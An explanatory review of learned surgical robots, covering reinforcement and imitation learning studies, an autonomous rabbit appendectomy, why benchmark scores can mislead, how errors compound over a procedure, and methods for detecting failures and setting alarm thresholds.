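Other teams have trained robots to do an assistant's work while a surgeon operates. Long, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published the best-known of these studies in 2025. They used reinforcement learning, which improves a control policy through trial and error by rewarding good performance. Trial and error on patients is unacceptable, so the team trained the policies in SurRoL, a surgical simulator it had developed, then transferred them to a real surgical robot called Sentire without further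 training. Separate vision software analysed the endoscope's images and estimated depth.

The robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, according to the university's announcement of the study (CUHK, 2025). The university calls this the first test of several automated surgical tasks in a live animal. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* reports that the animal was a single pig of about 30 kilograms, so "clinical" in the title is misleading. The team had also tested the system on pig stomachs outside the body.

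These policies worked in a living body even though simulated tissue only approximates real tissue. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found only seven studies that had tested the same surgical policy both in simulation and on a physical robot. The success rate on the real robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower. A good simulator score is therefore weak evidence by itself of how a policy will do on a real robot.

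Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, automated a smaller job, that of the assistant who takes hold of the thread after each of the surgeon's stitches, pulls it through and lets go. The team recorded 160 demonstrations of this on an inexpensive, open-source robot arm and used them to train four kinds of policy. They tried one of these, a general robot model called π0, with a surgeon sewing, and it completed 92 percent of the stitches. The team identifies depth perception and gripper design as the main things to improve.

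In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, a robot held the camera while a surgeon removed kidneys from live pigs. The study also compared the robot with human assistants at three levels of experience in a simulated gallbladder operation. The same surgeon operated throughout so that differences in surgical technique wouldn't affect the result.

Robots labelled "assistants" perform tasks in which mistakes have very different consequences. Fumbling a thread or pointing a camera badly usually delays the surgeon, but a misplaced clip can block a vessel the patient needs. Good results with a thread or a camera are therefore weak evidence that a robot is ready to clip vessels.

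### Learning appendectomy from a surgeon's own instruments

The learned system that has gone furthest in live animals removes the appendix. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues describe a learned policy that operated on live rabbits with electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with an electric current. They believe it is the first learned policy to perform electrosurgery on a living animal. Ten of the 13 authors list an affiliation with Rosota, a company in Seoul.

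The team set out to address a shortage of training data. Teleoperated robots record every movement the surgeon makes, but most keyhole surgery still uses hand-held instruments and leaves only video. The team therefore built a small sensor unit that clips onto the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the patient. It measures how the shaft tilts and rolls, how deep it reaches and how far the instrument's jaws are open. Because the shaft pivots where it enters the body, these readings are enough to reconstruct the movement of the tip. Surgeons could then produce training data while operating as usual, and the team collected no demonstrations on the robot itself.

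In the first version of the unit, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second after the tilt reading, so the recordings paired each inward movement with the wrong angle. The team measured each sensor's delay by comparing its readings with the known position of a robot arm, then shifted the recordings to correct for it. This reduced the depth error during movement from 2.7 to 1.4 millimetres. The trained policy lifted the simulated appendix in 81 percent of attempts with the correction and 19 percent without it.

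The policy is a diffusion network, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a sequence of movements. Each sequence covers 1.6 seconds for both arms. Its inputs are the endoscope image and the position of the instruments over the last fifth of a second. These are not enough to determine how far the operation has progressed, so the policy also needs the current phase as an input: approaching the appendix to grasp it, lifting it, approaching it to cut, or cutting.

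### Comparing 31 designs

Before any live operation, Yee and colleagues trained 31 versions of the system on 533 recordings from rabbit cadavers and compared them in a simulator, running each one 16 times. The simulated organs were modelled on a cadaver they had scanned. These tests were closed-loop, meaning the robot's movements changed what it saw next. The team also calculated each version's error on recorded data, or how far its output differed from the surgeon's actions in recordings it had not trained on.

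The paper's main safety measure was the trocar violation. A trocar is the tube an instrument enters the abdomen through, and the instrument's shaft should pivot at this entry point without pushing sideways. In the simulator, the shaft strayed from the pivot point when the policy pressed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into something solid. A deviation of more than 10 millimetres counted as a violation and ended the run.

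One set of comparisons tested how much of the vision network to retrain. This network, DINOv3, had already learned general visual features from other images. The team either left it frozen or retrained its last few blocks of layers on the surgical recordings. In the table of results, a "full approach" means that the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on tissue without a violation.

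| Blocks retrained | Error on recorded data | Runs with a safety violation | Runs with a full approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

As the team retrained more of the network, the error on recorded data fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of runs with a safety violation rose from 6 to 69 percent. Choosing the version with the lowest error would therefore have meant choosing the most dangerous of the five. Similarly, the policy trained without the timing correction had a lower error on recorded data than the one trained with it (0.138 against 0.148), but it usually failed to lift the appendix.

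Each version had 16 runs, so 6 percent is one run and 69 percent is eleven. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller differences are uncertain. The chosen version, with one block retrained, had three violations and the frozen network had one, too small a difference to establish which is safer.

Safety violations alone would also have been a poor basis for choosing a version, because a robot that does nothing commits none. The team therefore selected the version with the most full approaches. They say the frozen network avoided violations partly because it never closed the jaws on tissue. That is hard to reconcile with its 44 percent rate of full approaches, since a full approach is supposed to include closing the jaws. GR00T-H, a much more general model built for medical robots, also had few violations but never completed a full approach.

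The team next ran the chosen version on two real robot arms with a rabbit cadaver, for about 18 minutes of policy control over 15 sessions. There were no violations, and the shaft never strayed more than 0.23 millimetres from its pivot point. The simulator had probably exaggerated this danger, which is safer than underestimating it.

### The live rabbits

For the live operations, the team retrained the policy from scratch on 849 demonstrations, a little over two hours of recordings from four live rabbits. In most of these demonstrations, the surgeon rehearsed the cut with the current off. Only the final recording from each animal included a real electrosurgical cut, so the training data contained at most four real cuts.

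It then operated on four other rabbits in a single day. In each one the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting position against the range in the demonstrations, and handed over control. The surgeon could take it back at any time. Because a stray burst of current could burn healthy tissue, the electrosurgical tool fired only if five conditions held:

- the policy's signal for firing was above a set threshold;
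- the policy had requested firing twice in a row;
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed;
- the system was armed;
- an interlock for the operator permitted firing.

The policy completed the appendectomy in three of the four rabbits, each time in one continuous run from the first approach to the final cut, without the surgeon touching the instruments. The runs lasted 34, 17 and 15 seconds. The tool fired for 10.8 seconds in total, always with its jaws closed. The shaft was never more than 0.84 millimetres from its pivot point, and the system would have aborted at 5 millimetres.

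The fourth run ended at the handover. The surgeon passed control to the robot while its left arm was close to its joint limits, and a program that enforces those limits stopped the arm before the policy could move it. The surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation, and the team found no visible abnormality.

Yee and colleagues attribute the failed run to the controller, not the policy. That is fair when judging the policy, but the success rate for the whole system is three out of four, because a patient needs the handover to work as much as the cutting. The controller did respond well, stopping the arm before anything touched tissue. The starting positions were a weak point in other runs too. In two of the three successful runs, only four of the six measured values were within the range of the demonstrations when the policy took over. The policy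 still succeeded, but two cases don't show how far outside that range it could safely start.

The surgeon also had to tell the policy which phase it was in by pressing a key, because the separate network the team had built to identify the phase from video was unreliable. On the cadaver, that network had typically jumped to the final phase within about 11 seconds. In the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 percent of the time, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random. The policy still relied on this network to estimate how far through each phase it was.

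Phase errors greatly reduced performance in the simulator, where replacing the correct phase with the output of a network trained on the demonstration videos lowered the rate of full approaches from 81 to 25 percent. In the live operations, the policy could make each movement well, but a person had to decide when to lift and when to cut. The paper therefore describes the arrangement as shared autonomy, not full autonomy. It seems closest to level 2 on the 2017 scale.

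The five firing conditions have a similar limit. They make an accidental burst of current unlikely, but none of them checks what the jaws are holding. If the policy had closed the jaws on a loop of bowel during the cutting phase, every condition could still have been met, and only the surgeon watching the screen could have stopped the current.

Yee and colleagues also conclude that a policy for live tissue must train on demonstrations from live tissue. They base this on their finding that training on cadavers first brought almost no benefit once the policy had at least half of the live recordings. They didn't test a cadaver-only policy in a live animal, so they can't say how badly it would have done.

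The policy controlled instruments inside living animals for just over a minute in total. That was enough to show that recordings from hand-held surgery can train a robot to cut living tissue. But it left little time for anything to go wrong, and the paper reports no major bleeding or other emergency that would have tested the policy's response.

### Tests in people

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* covers 220 studies of learned surgical robots published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot autonomously carrying out a reinforcement-learning policy inside a person. Most of the studies ran tests only in simulation.

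*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, mentions a first study in people of a robotic tool that gains access to the inner ear by itself so that a surgeon can insert a cochlear implant. The review doesn't describe the tool as learned. If it follows a fixed program, it is closer to the robots that mill bone than to SRT-H or the rabbit experiments.

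## Why can a robot with a high test score fail on a patient?

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare robots under the same conditions. The score is usually a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot met the benchmark's definition of success. It measures only how one robot performed one task in one setting, and it doesn't reflect anything the definition leaves out.

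A robot with a higher success rate can place a needle less accurately. *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a robot picks up a needle, drives it through both sides of a wound in a practice pad and ties a knot. The needle pass counts as a success if the needle gets through both sides within two minutes, wherever it goes in. The team measured accuracy separately, using ink visible only under ultraviolet light. A policy with no information about the target passed the needle in all ten trials but missed the intended entry point by 3.2 millimetres on average. When the team marked the target on the camera image, the same kind of policy succeeded in nine trials and missed by 1.3 millimetres.

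A robot can also perform better with a surgeon than its benchmark score suggests. Wang and colleagues' thread-pulling robot completed 92 percent of stitches when working with a surgeon, but the same policy scored only 75 percent on their benchmark, where it had to grasp a stationary thread without help. During real sewing, the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do for human assistants.

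### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. The shift is large when a robot trained on phantoms first touches real tissue. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *SurgVIL*, using a research version of the da Vinci robot. They trained three policies: ACT, a fairly small network trained only on their data, and π0 and GR00T-H, which are larger and pretrained.

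In the first task, the robot had to grasp a surgical needle and lift it. The basic training set was 500 demonstrations on a practice pad, and the team then tried to improve the policies with 500 clips of real surgery. The clips did not include a record of the instruments' movements, so the team used software to estimate the instrument's position by adjusting a three-dimensional model until it matched each frame. These estimates were off by about 6 millimetres on average. Some versions of the policies also received the needle's position and direction, estimated from the first image.

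Each policy had 20 trials in each setting. The table gives the success rates.

| Policy | Training data | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 500 pad demonstrations | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| ACT | 1,000 pad demonstrations | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| ACT | 500 pad, 500 video clips | 85% | 50% | 20% |
| ACT | Same, plus needle position | 90% | 65% | 40% |
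| π0 | 500 pad demonstrations | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| π0 | 1,000 pad demonstrations | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 500 pad, 500 video clips | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| π0 | Same, plus needle position | 75% | 40% | 25% |
| GR00T-H | 500 pad demonstrations | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| GR00T-H | 1,000 pad demonstrations | 90% | 25% | 20% |
| GR00T-H | 500 pad, 500 video clips | 85% | 50% | 35% |
| GR00T-H | Same, plus needle position | 95% | 70% | 45% |

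ACT picked up the needle in 85 percent of trials on the pad and in 5 percent on each kind of tissue. Doubling the number of pad demonstrations raised its pad score to 95 percent, while its score on pig organs fell to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra practice fitted the policy more closely to the pad. A developer who tested only on the pad would have seen the improvement and missed the failure on tissue.

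The videos helped a lot, but even the best version scored only 45 percent on the chicken. The policies needed the videos' estimated movements as well as the pictures. When the team kept the videos but set all the movement data in them to zero, the average gain on tissue fell from 16.7 percentage points to 2.5.

In the second task, people had already placed three clips on a gallbladder's duct or artery, and the robot had to cut it without hurting other tissue. The basic training set was 700 demonstrations on a phantom, and the team added 700 excerpts from ImitateCholec, the pig gallbladder recordings described earlier. In the abnormal organs used for the test, the duct and artery had swapped positions or were not fully dissected.

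| Policy | Training data | Phantom | Normal pig gallbladder | Abnormal pig gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Phantom only | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| ACT | Phantom and videos | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| π0 | Phantom only | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| π0 | Phantom and videos | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| GR00T-H | Phantom only | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| GR00T-H | Phantom and videos | 70% | 55% | 50% |

With phantom training alone, the policies did about equally badly on normal and abnormal organs, presumably because both looked unfamiliar. Adding the videos helped more on the normal organs, which had the duct on the left, as in the videos. The abnormal organs therefore better indicate how these policies would perform on a patient unlike those in the training data, and no policy succeeded on more than half of them. All these organs came from dead animals, so a living patient would introduce further differences.

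Changes outside the tissue can also make a robot fail. Wang and colleagues trained their policies with a blue surgical drape around the artificial skin, then removed the drape so the cameras could see the table and the clutter on it. π0's success rate fell from 75 to 50 percent, ACT's from 50 to 10, and a diffusion policy's from 65 to 10. The diffusion policy made no coherent attempt in 90 percent of the trials. ACT mostly misjudged the distance to the thread, and the team suspects it had learned to judge depth from the background.

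### How errors add up over a procedure

Even in familiar conditions, small failure rates add up over a long sequence such as SRT-H's 17 tasks. A robot that completed each task 99 percent of the time and could not recover from errors would fail in about one in six operations (1 − 0.99^17 ≈ 0.16). *STITCH* (2024), a paper on robotic suturing, reports the same problem in earlier work, where single steps succeeded about 90 percent of the time but whole sequences succeeded much less often.

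Wang and colleagues' small trial with a surgeon shows how occasional failures add up over a series of stitches. The robot handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly but completed only three of the five rounds of five stitches without a failure. If each stitch has a 92 percent chance of success, independent of the others, 66 percent of rounds should succeed, which is close to the 60 percent observed.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that earlier results don't change the chance of success at later tasks. In practice, one error often makes the next more likely. For example, a clip placed slightly too close to its neighbour leaves less room for the scissors, and the camera then shows a scene unlike the tidy ones in the training data. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models this by adding a fixed amount to the robot's error rate after each error, until the robot fails at every step.

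The same thing happens within a single task, where each slightly off-course movement changes the next image the robot sees. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) tested six policies that choose one movement at a time, and their average success rates over 51 tasks ranged from 0.5 to 9.8 percent. Policies that plan a short sequence of movements at once, as SRT-H does, suffer less from this problem. Some benchmarks don't show it at all. In SutureBot, a person resets the scene after a failed task, so the next task starts from a tidy position that the robot would not have reached by itself.

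The independence assumption can also fail because some patients are harder to operate on than others. Suppose a robot never fails in nine patients out of ten, but succeeds at each task only 90 percent of the time in the tenth. Its average success rate per task is still 99 percent. It completes about 92 percent of operations overall, better than the 84 percent calculated above, but only 17 percent of those on the difficult patients. Those patients would be much safer with a surgeon, but they would have to be identified before the operation.

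A robot completes considerably more operations if it can recover from its mistakes. If it notices and repairs 80 percent of its failures, its effective success rate per task rises from 99 to 99.8 percent, and it completes about 97 percent of operations. This is why a robot that makes frequent small mistakes, as SRT-H did, can still finish every run. Haworth and colleagues trained the robot to recover by running an early policy to see how it failed, then recording people as they corrected those failures. These recordings made up 454 of their 1,890 demonstrations.

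But some errors can't be repaired. If one in ten of the original failures does permanent damage, the risk is 0.1 percent per task, or about 1.7 percent over 17 tasks. That is about one patient in 60, even if the robot corrects every other mistake.

### Why an average hides severity

Two robots could each complete 95 of 100 gallbladder removals, and so both score 95 percent, but fail in very different ways. In its five failures, the first robot stops and a surgeon finishes the operation, so the patient spends some extra time under anaesthetic. The second robot mistakes the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, for the cystic duct, the short tube from the gallbladder that it was supposed to cut. It cuts the wrong duct in five patients, a serious injury that may need major reconstructive surgery. A third robot that completed only 80 operations and stopped safely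 in the rest would be a much better choice than the second.

Surgeons also misidentify anatomy. Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*, cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that traced 97 percent to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct, and only 3 percent to poor technical skill. A robot that made the same mistake could cut smoothly and accurately through the wrong tube. Chen and colleagues saw policies trained on phantoms approach the wrong tube on pig gallbladders. Their benchmark counts a trial as a failure if the robot runs out of time or if someone has to stop it from damaging tissue, so the success rates don't show how many failures were dangerous.

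Counting dangerous failures separately from ordinary ones would help, because both lower a success rate equally. *EndoRSI* (2026), which tested a robot that steers an endoscope through a hole in a silicone phantom, divides the results into successes, ordinary failures and emergency stops. The team abandoned the test of one version after 16 emergency stops in a row. The success rate for those runs would also have been zero if all 16 had been ordinary failures.

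A run can also count as a success and still be unsafe. *SSP* (2026) reports that in simulated surgical tasks, policies without safety constraints touched forbidden zones in up to 100 percent of trials. It therefore gives two success rates, one for all completed runs and one for only those that stayed out of the forbidden zones.

The largest test of this kind, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes from outside medicine. It re-examined simulated robots doing tabletop and kitchen tasks, and checked each run for problems such as excessive force, a tilted load or an object knocked aside. Fifteen tabletop policies had success rates above 90 percent, yet 18 to 28 percent of their runs broke at least one safety rule. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one. One newer policy succeeded 25 percentage points more often than an older one, but it was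 safe in 72 percent of runs, compared with 77 percent for the older policy.

Fan and colleagues also score how badly a run broke the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a force limit of 200 newtons, a push of 201 newtons scores almost 0, and a push of 400 or more scores 1. A surgical version would need its own limits, because forces suitable for furniture would destroy a bile duct. These limits would be difficult to set because the safe force depends on the tissue and how diseased it is.

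### Scores on recorded data

Error on recorded data is the easiest score to obtain because the robot doesn't move, so nobody has to supervise it or reset a scene. But the policy is tested only on situations that a competent person got into. In one comparison by Yee and colleagues, this error fell as safety violations rose.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared robot policies' error on recordings of a person doing a task with their success in 930 real trials, in which a cheap robot arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96 percent of its trials the arm never left its resting position. This fault could not be detected from the recordings because the person in them always started moving eventually. When Cowling cut the idle moments from the start of the training recordings,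 the success rate rose from 5 to 49 percent, although the error on recordings also rose slightly.

Recorded data is still useful for some purposes. Cowling found that, within each policy design, lower error on this data went with higher success, but error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. *WorldToken* (2026) compared 50 simulated policies and also found that lower error generally went with higher success. It attributes some of the exceptions to the fact that a recorded movement may be only one of several good ones, so a policy can have a higher error because it chose another.

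Surgical robotics researchers still rely on these scores. Haworth and colleagues used error on recordings to choose the final version of each policy, and Chen and colleagues used it to decide how much weight to give the videos. Both teams then tested on a real robot, which makes this less worrying, but they may already have discarded better policies.

### How well do researchers test surgical AI?

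Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* that poor testing is common throughout the field. They studied software that interprets surgical video, for example by outlining instruments or identifying the phase of an operation. Many surgical robots need such software. One example is the network that misjudged the phase in the rabbit operations.

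The team drew up its list of flaws with 92 experts from 68 institutions, using a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until they largely agree. The result was 18 flaws: six in the data, seven in the choice of measure and five in how researchers combine and report results. The team then looked for these flaws in 46 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging and computer-assisted surgery:

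- The median test set had 22 videos.
- 77 percent of papers did not assess anything specific to video, such as whether the output was stable from one moment to the next.
- 66 percent did not clearly explain how they had combined results into a final score.
- Only 47 percent stated explicitly that they had kept a test set untouched during development.
- One paper gave confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is.
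- One paper gave enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

A second, simpler check of 89 papers from the 2025 meeting, done by only one person, found no general improvement. The share of papers that left it unclear whether the test set was untouched doubled from 37 to 74 percent.

Reinke and colleagues also reanalysed existing results to see how much the flaws matter. Thousands of frames from one operation look much alike, so treating each as a separate test makes a result seem more certain than it is. When the team allowed for this, the confidence intervals became about twice as wide for outlining instruments and up to 13 times as wide for recognising surgical actions. Likewise, in robot tests, 20 cuts on one gallbladder are weaker evidence about the next patient than one cut on each of 20 gallbladders.

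Average scores hid failures here too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical score for outlining instruments fell by 0.34 in frames where instruments crossed, which is when a robot most needs to tell them apart. The way researchers averaged scores also affected which program came first. When the team recalculated a competition's results by operation, by surgical phase and in other reasonable ways, the winner changed in 80 percent of the alternative rankings.

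The experts agreed on 124 recommendations, including that researchers should fix their thresholds and test sets before seeing any results, calculate uncertainty by patient, and separately report results under difficult conditions such as smoke or crossed instruments. Researchers should also define in advance which failures would rule out clinical use, even if the average score is high. This last recommendation seems the most valuable for robots, because it would have distinguished between the two gallbladder robots above.

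The survey covered only one conference, and many of the papers presented early methods that were not close to being used on patients. Poor reporting also doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. Still, Reinke and colleagues give an example of good scores that didn't carry over to the clinic. Software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy had improved detection in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not help doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It also lengthened the procedure and flagged more irrelevant findings.

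### Why researchers still need benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. If every team uses its own task, organs and definition of success, nobody can tell which design is better, and testing every early design on live animals would be slow and cruel. *SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) is a shared test for vision-language-action models, which take in images and a written instruction and output movements. It has eight tasks in the SurRoL simulator, and the team ran four models 50 times on each task.

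| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Cauterise a marked site | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze among other objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among other objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct part of a vessel | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
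| Place gauze on a bleeding site | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Because all the models faced the same tasks, the results show where each design is weak. OpenVLA was good at finding the right place on an organ but often failed to close its gripper properly. The two π models could grasp gauze but did badly on tasks involving an organ, perhaps because their earlier training included nothing similar. All four models struggled with the needle, whose thin, curved shape makes it hard to choose the right grip. SmolVLA never picked up the gauze after training on several tasks together, but succeeded 82 percent of the time after training on that task alone, so its problem was learning several tasks at once.

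A single overall score would have hidden most of this. OpenVLA has the highest average across the eight tasks, about 25 percent, but it never completed either of the two that require carrying an object to a target.

The simulator is also much simpler than surgery. Its gripper grips an object once preset conditions on position and movement are met, so the test can't show whether a real grip would slip or tear tissue. The score records only whether the robot finished within a limited number of steps, not what it touched on the way. Because of these simplifications, a model that scored 100 percent would still need to be tested on tissue, although one that can't pick up a needle in the simulator is clearly not ready for patients.

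More realistic simulation may narrow that gap. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested a version of SRT-H in a simulator that uses a trained network to generate what the robot's camera would see. On three clipping and cutting tasks with pig gallbladders, the success rates in simulation were almost identical to those on the real robot. This is encouraging, but three trials per task are too few to show whether the simulator would reproduce a rare and dangerous failure.

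## Can a robot recognise a case it cannot handle?

So far, robots can recognise cases they cannot handle only in a limited sense. In laboratory tests, they can often detect that a movement has gone wrong, for example that a needle has slipped out of the gripper. Researchers have barely begun to test them on a different problem, deciding that a patient's anatomy is too unclear to continue.

### Adaptation and judgement

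When tissue slips, a robot can grasp it again, and the camera soon shows whether the second attempt worked. The robot has changed its movement, but the goal is the same. Clinical judgement concerns the goal itself: whether the anatomy is clear enough, whether the plan should change, and whether the operation should stop.

SRT-H's corrections on pig gallbladders were all adaptations, so they do not show that it can recognise a case it cannot handle. Its project page says people should be able to step in easily when something unexpected happens, for example by speaking to the robot, so the design leaves people to judge when to intervene.

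In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI can take over this part of the work. They cite Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people have practical knowledge they can't put into words. Surgeons acquire such knowledge through practice and use it when they meet an unexpected finding, unusual anatomy or the effects of earlier surgery. This is a good argument against robots that need someone to write down every rule, but a weaker one against imitation learning, which copies what surgeons do without asking them to explain it. Still, a robot trained this way can only copy what its recordings contain, and recordings of successful operations contain few decisions to stop.

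### What a surgeon checks before cutting

In gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the common bile duct alone. In 1995 the American surgeon Steven Strasberg and colleagues described a check to make before cutting, the critical view of safety. It has three requirements:

- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the cystic duct, the liver and the duct that drains the liver.
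- The surgeon has freed the lowest part of the gallbladder from the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

If the surgeon can't meet all three, the safe course is not to clip anything yet. The surgeon can X-ray the ducts with dye, ask a colleague, switch to open surgery or remove only part of the gallbladder.

The critical view check guards against the visual illusion behind most bile duct injuries because it applies whether or not the surgeon has doubts. A rule to stop when in doubt would not help much, since a surgeon who has mistaken the common duct for the cystic duct may feel quite certain.

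Guidelines from several surgical societies recommend the check, but Mascagni and colleagues cite video audits in which surgeons achieved it correctly in only 9 to 16 percent of operations. If those audits are typical, a policy trained on ordinary surgical recordings would learn mostly from surgeons who clipped without completing the check. Developers could not identify these recordings as bad examples from the patients' outcomes, because the anatomy is usually what the surgeon thought it was.

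SRT-H was not trained to recognise cases it could not handle, because people had exposed the two tubes and excluded abnormal organs beforehand. The policy learned where to put the clips once the anatomy was clear, but it did not practise exposing the anatomy, and its training included no examples in which the clips should be left off.

Software could learn to make this check separately. Mascagni and colleagues envisage programs that analyse the endoscope's video and prompt the surgeon when a safety criterion might be missed. A robot could use the same output to decide whether to start clipping, but its developers would need many expert-labelled recordings, including some with an inadequate view.

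### Disagreement among several networks

A more general approach is to estimate how uncertain a network's output is, whatever the reason. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or too limited a model, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the sensor data, and more training data doesn't remove it. An unfamiliar arrangement of ducts causes epistemic uncertainty, and smoke in front of the camera causes aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction matters because a robot can wait for smoke to clear, but waiting doesn't help it interpret unfamiliar ducts.

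One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs usually agree in situations that were common in the data and diverge in others. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used five such networks to control a research version of the da Vinci. The robot had to pull pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape, although the networks had trained only on a simulated soft box.

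The amount of disagreement predicted the robot's success poorly. The change in disagreement after the first movement was a much better predictor, because disagreement fell more sharply in successful trials than in failed ones. The team therefore had the robot hand over to a person if disagreement did not fall far enough.

In 40 trials, the robot would have failed 21 times by itself. A threshold based on the gripper's position caught 19 of those failures but also stopped four of the 19 trials that would have succeeded. The failure rate fell from 52.5 percent to 5 percent, but a person finished 23 of the 40 trials. By the same measure, a robot that always asked for help would have had no failures, as long as the person never failed.

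The threshold also did not transfer reliably to a two-armed task. In ten trials, it triggered seven requests for help when only one was necessary. A threshold based on the gripper's rotation triggered one request, in the right trial, although it had been less accurate in the one-armed trials. A hospital adding a new task would not know in advance which threshold to trust.

Checking for disagreement can miss errors of judgement, because networks that learn from the same recordings can learn the same mistake. If the cystic duct was on the left in every recording, all five networks might direct the clip applier to the left-hand tube even when it was a different structure, and their agreement would look like confidence.

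### Unfamiliar images and abnormal changes

Other detectors check whether the camera image resembles the training data. In random network distillation, for example, one network learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network becomes accurate on images like those it trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, point out that each image can look normal even when the sequence does not. A needle slowly sliding out of the gripper might be an example. Their detector learns from successful demonstrations how the scene normally changes over eight time steps, given the recent images and commanded movements. It then scores how much the actual changes differ from this pattern.

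The team compared methods on four tasks. A simulated robot picked up a needle and put a ring over a post, and a real da Vinci research robot pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt (a small tube). The test set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones.

| Method | Camera | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in the scene (new method) | On the instrument | 95.6% | 2.5% |
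| Abnormal change in the scene (new method) | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar image, scored by its improbability | On the instrument | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar image, random network distillation | On the instrument | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General vision-language model | On the instrument | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The new method was much better than the others with a camera near the instrument's tip, but with the fixed camera it missed more than half the failures. This matters for keyhole surgery because the instrument cameras used in SRT-H were too bulky for it, and an ordinary endoscope may give a view closer to the fixed camera's.

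The researchers also caused 230 of the 320 failures, for instance by opening the gripper or shifting the tissue. With the instrument camera, the method detected 98.7 percent of these, compared with 87.8 percent of the failures that arose naturally. On average, it detected a failure about one second after it began, or 3.4 seconds when the needle had started in an unfamiliar position. A robot can still pick up a dropped needle after that delay, but a clip can close before the method detects the failure.

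All these failures were problems of execution. If a robot smoothly clipped the common bile duct by mistake, the scene would change much as if it had clipped the correct tube, so this kind of detector might give no warning. Huang and colleagues plan to combine it with checks on the procedure itself, which seems necessary for any operation where the robot could carry out a wrong action smoothly.

### Conformal prediction

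Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it may go before the robot stops. Conformal prediction is a way to set that threshold from data. Huang and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Collect N successful runs for calibration, separate from the runs used for testing.
2. Record the highest score in each run.
3. Sort these N peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and set the threshold to the k-th lowest peak, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

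The team used 19 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. This gives k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. The peak of another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a one in 20 chance of being the highest and causing a false alarm.

The guarantee is that a new successful run will trigger an alarm with probability at most α, for any network and any score. It does not cover how many failures the detector will catch. With α set to 0.05, a detector that produced random numbers would also meet the guarantee, but it would catch only about 5 percent of failures.

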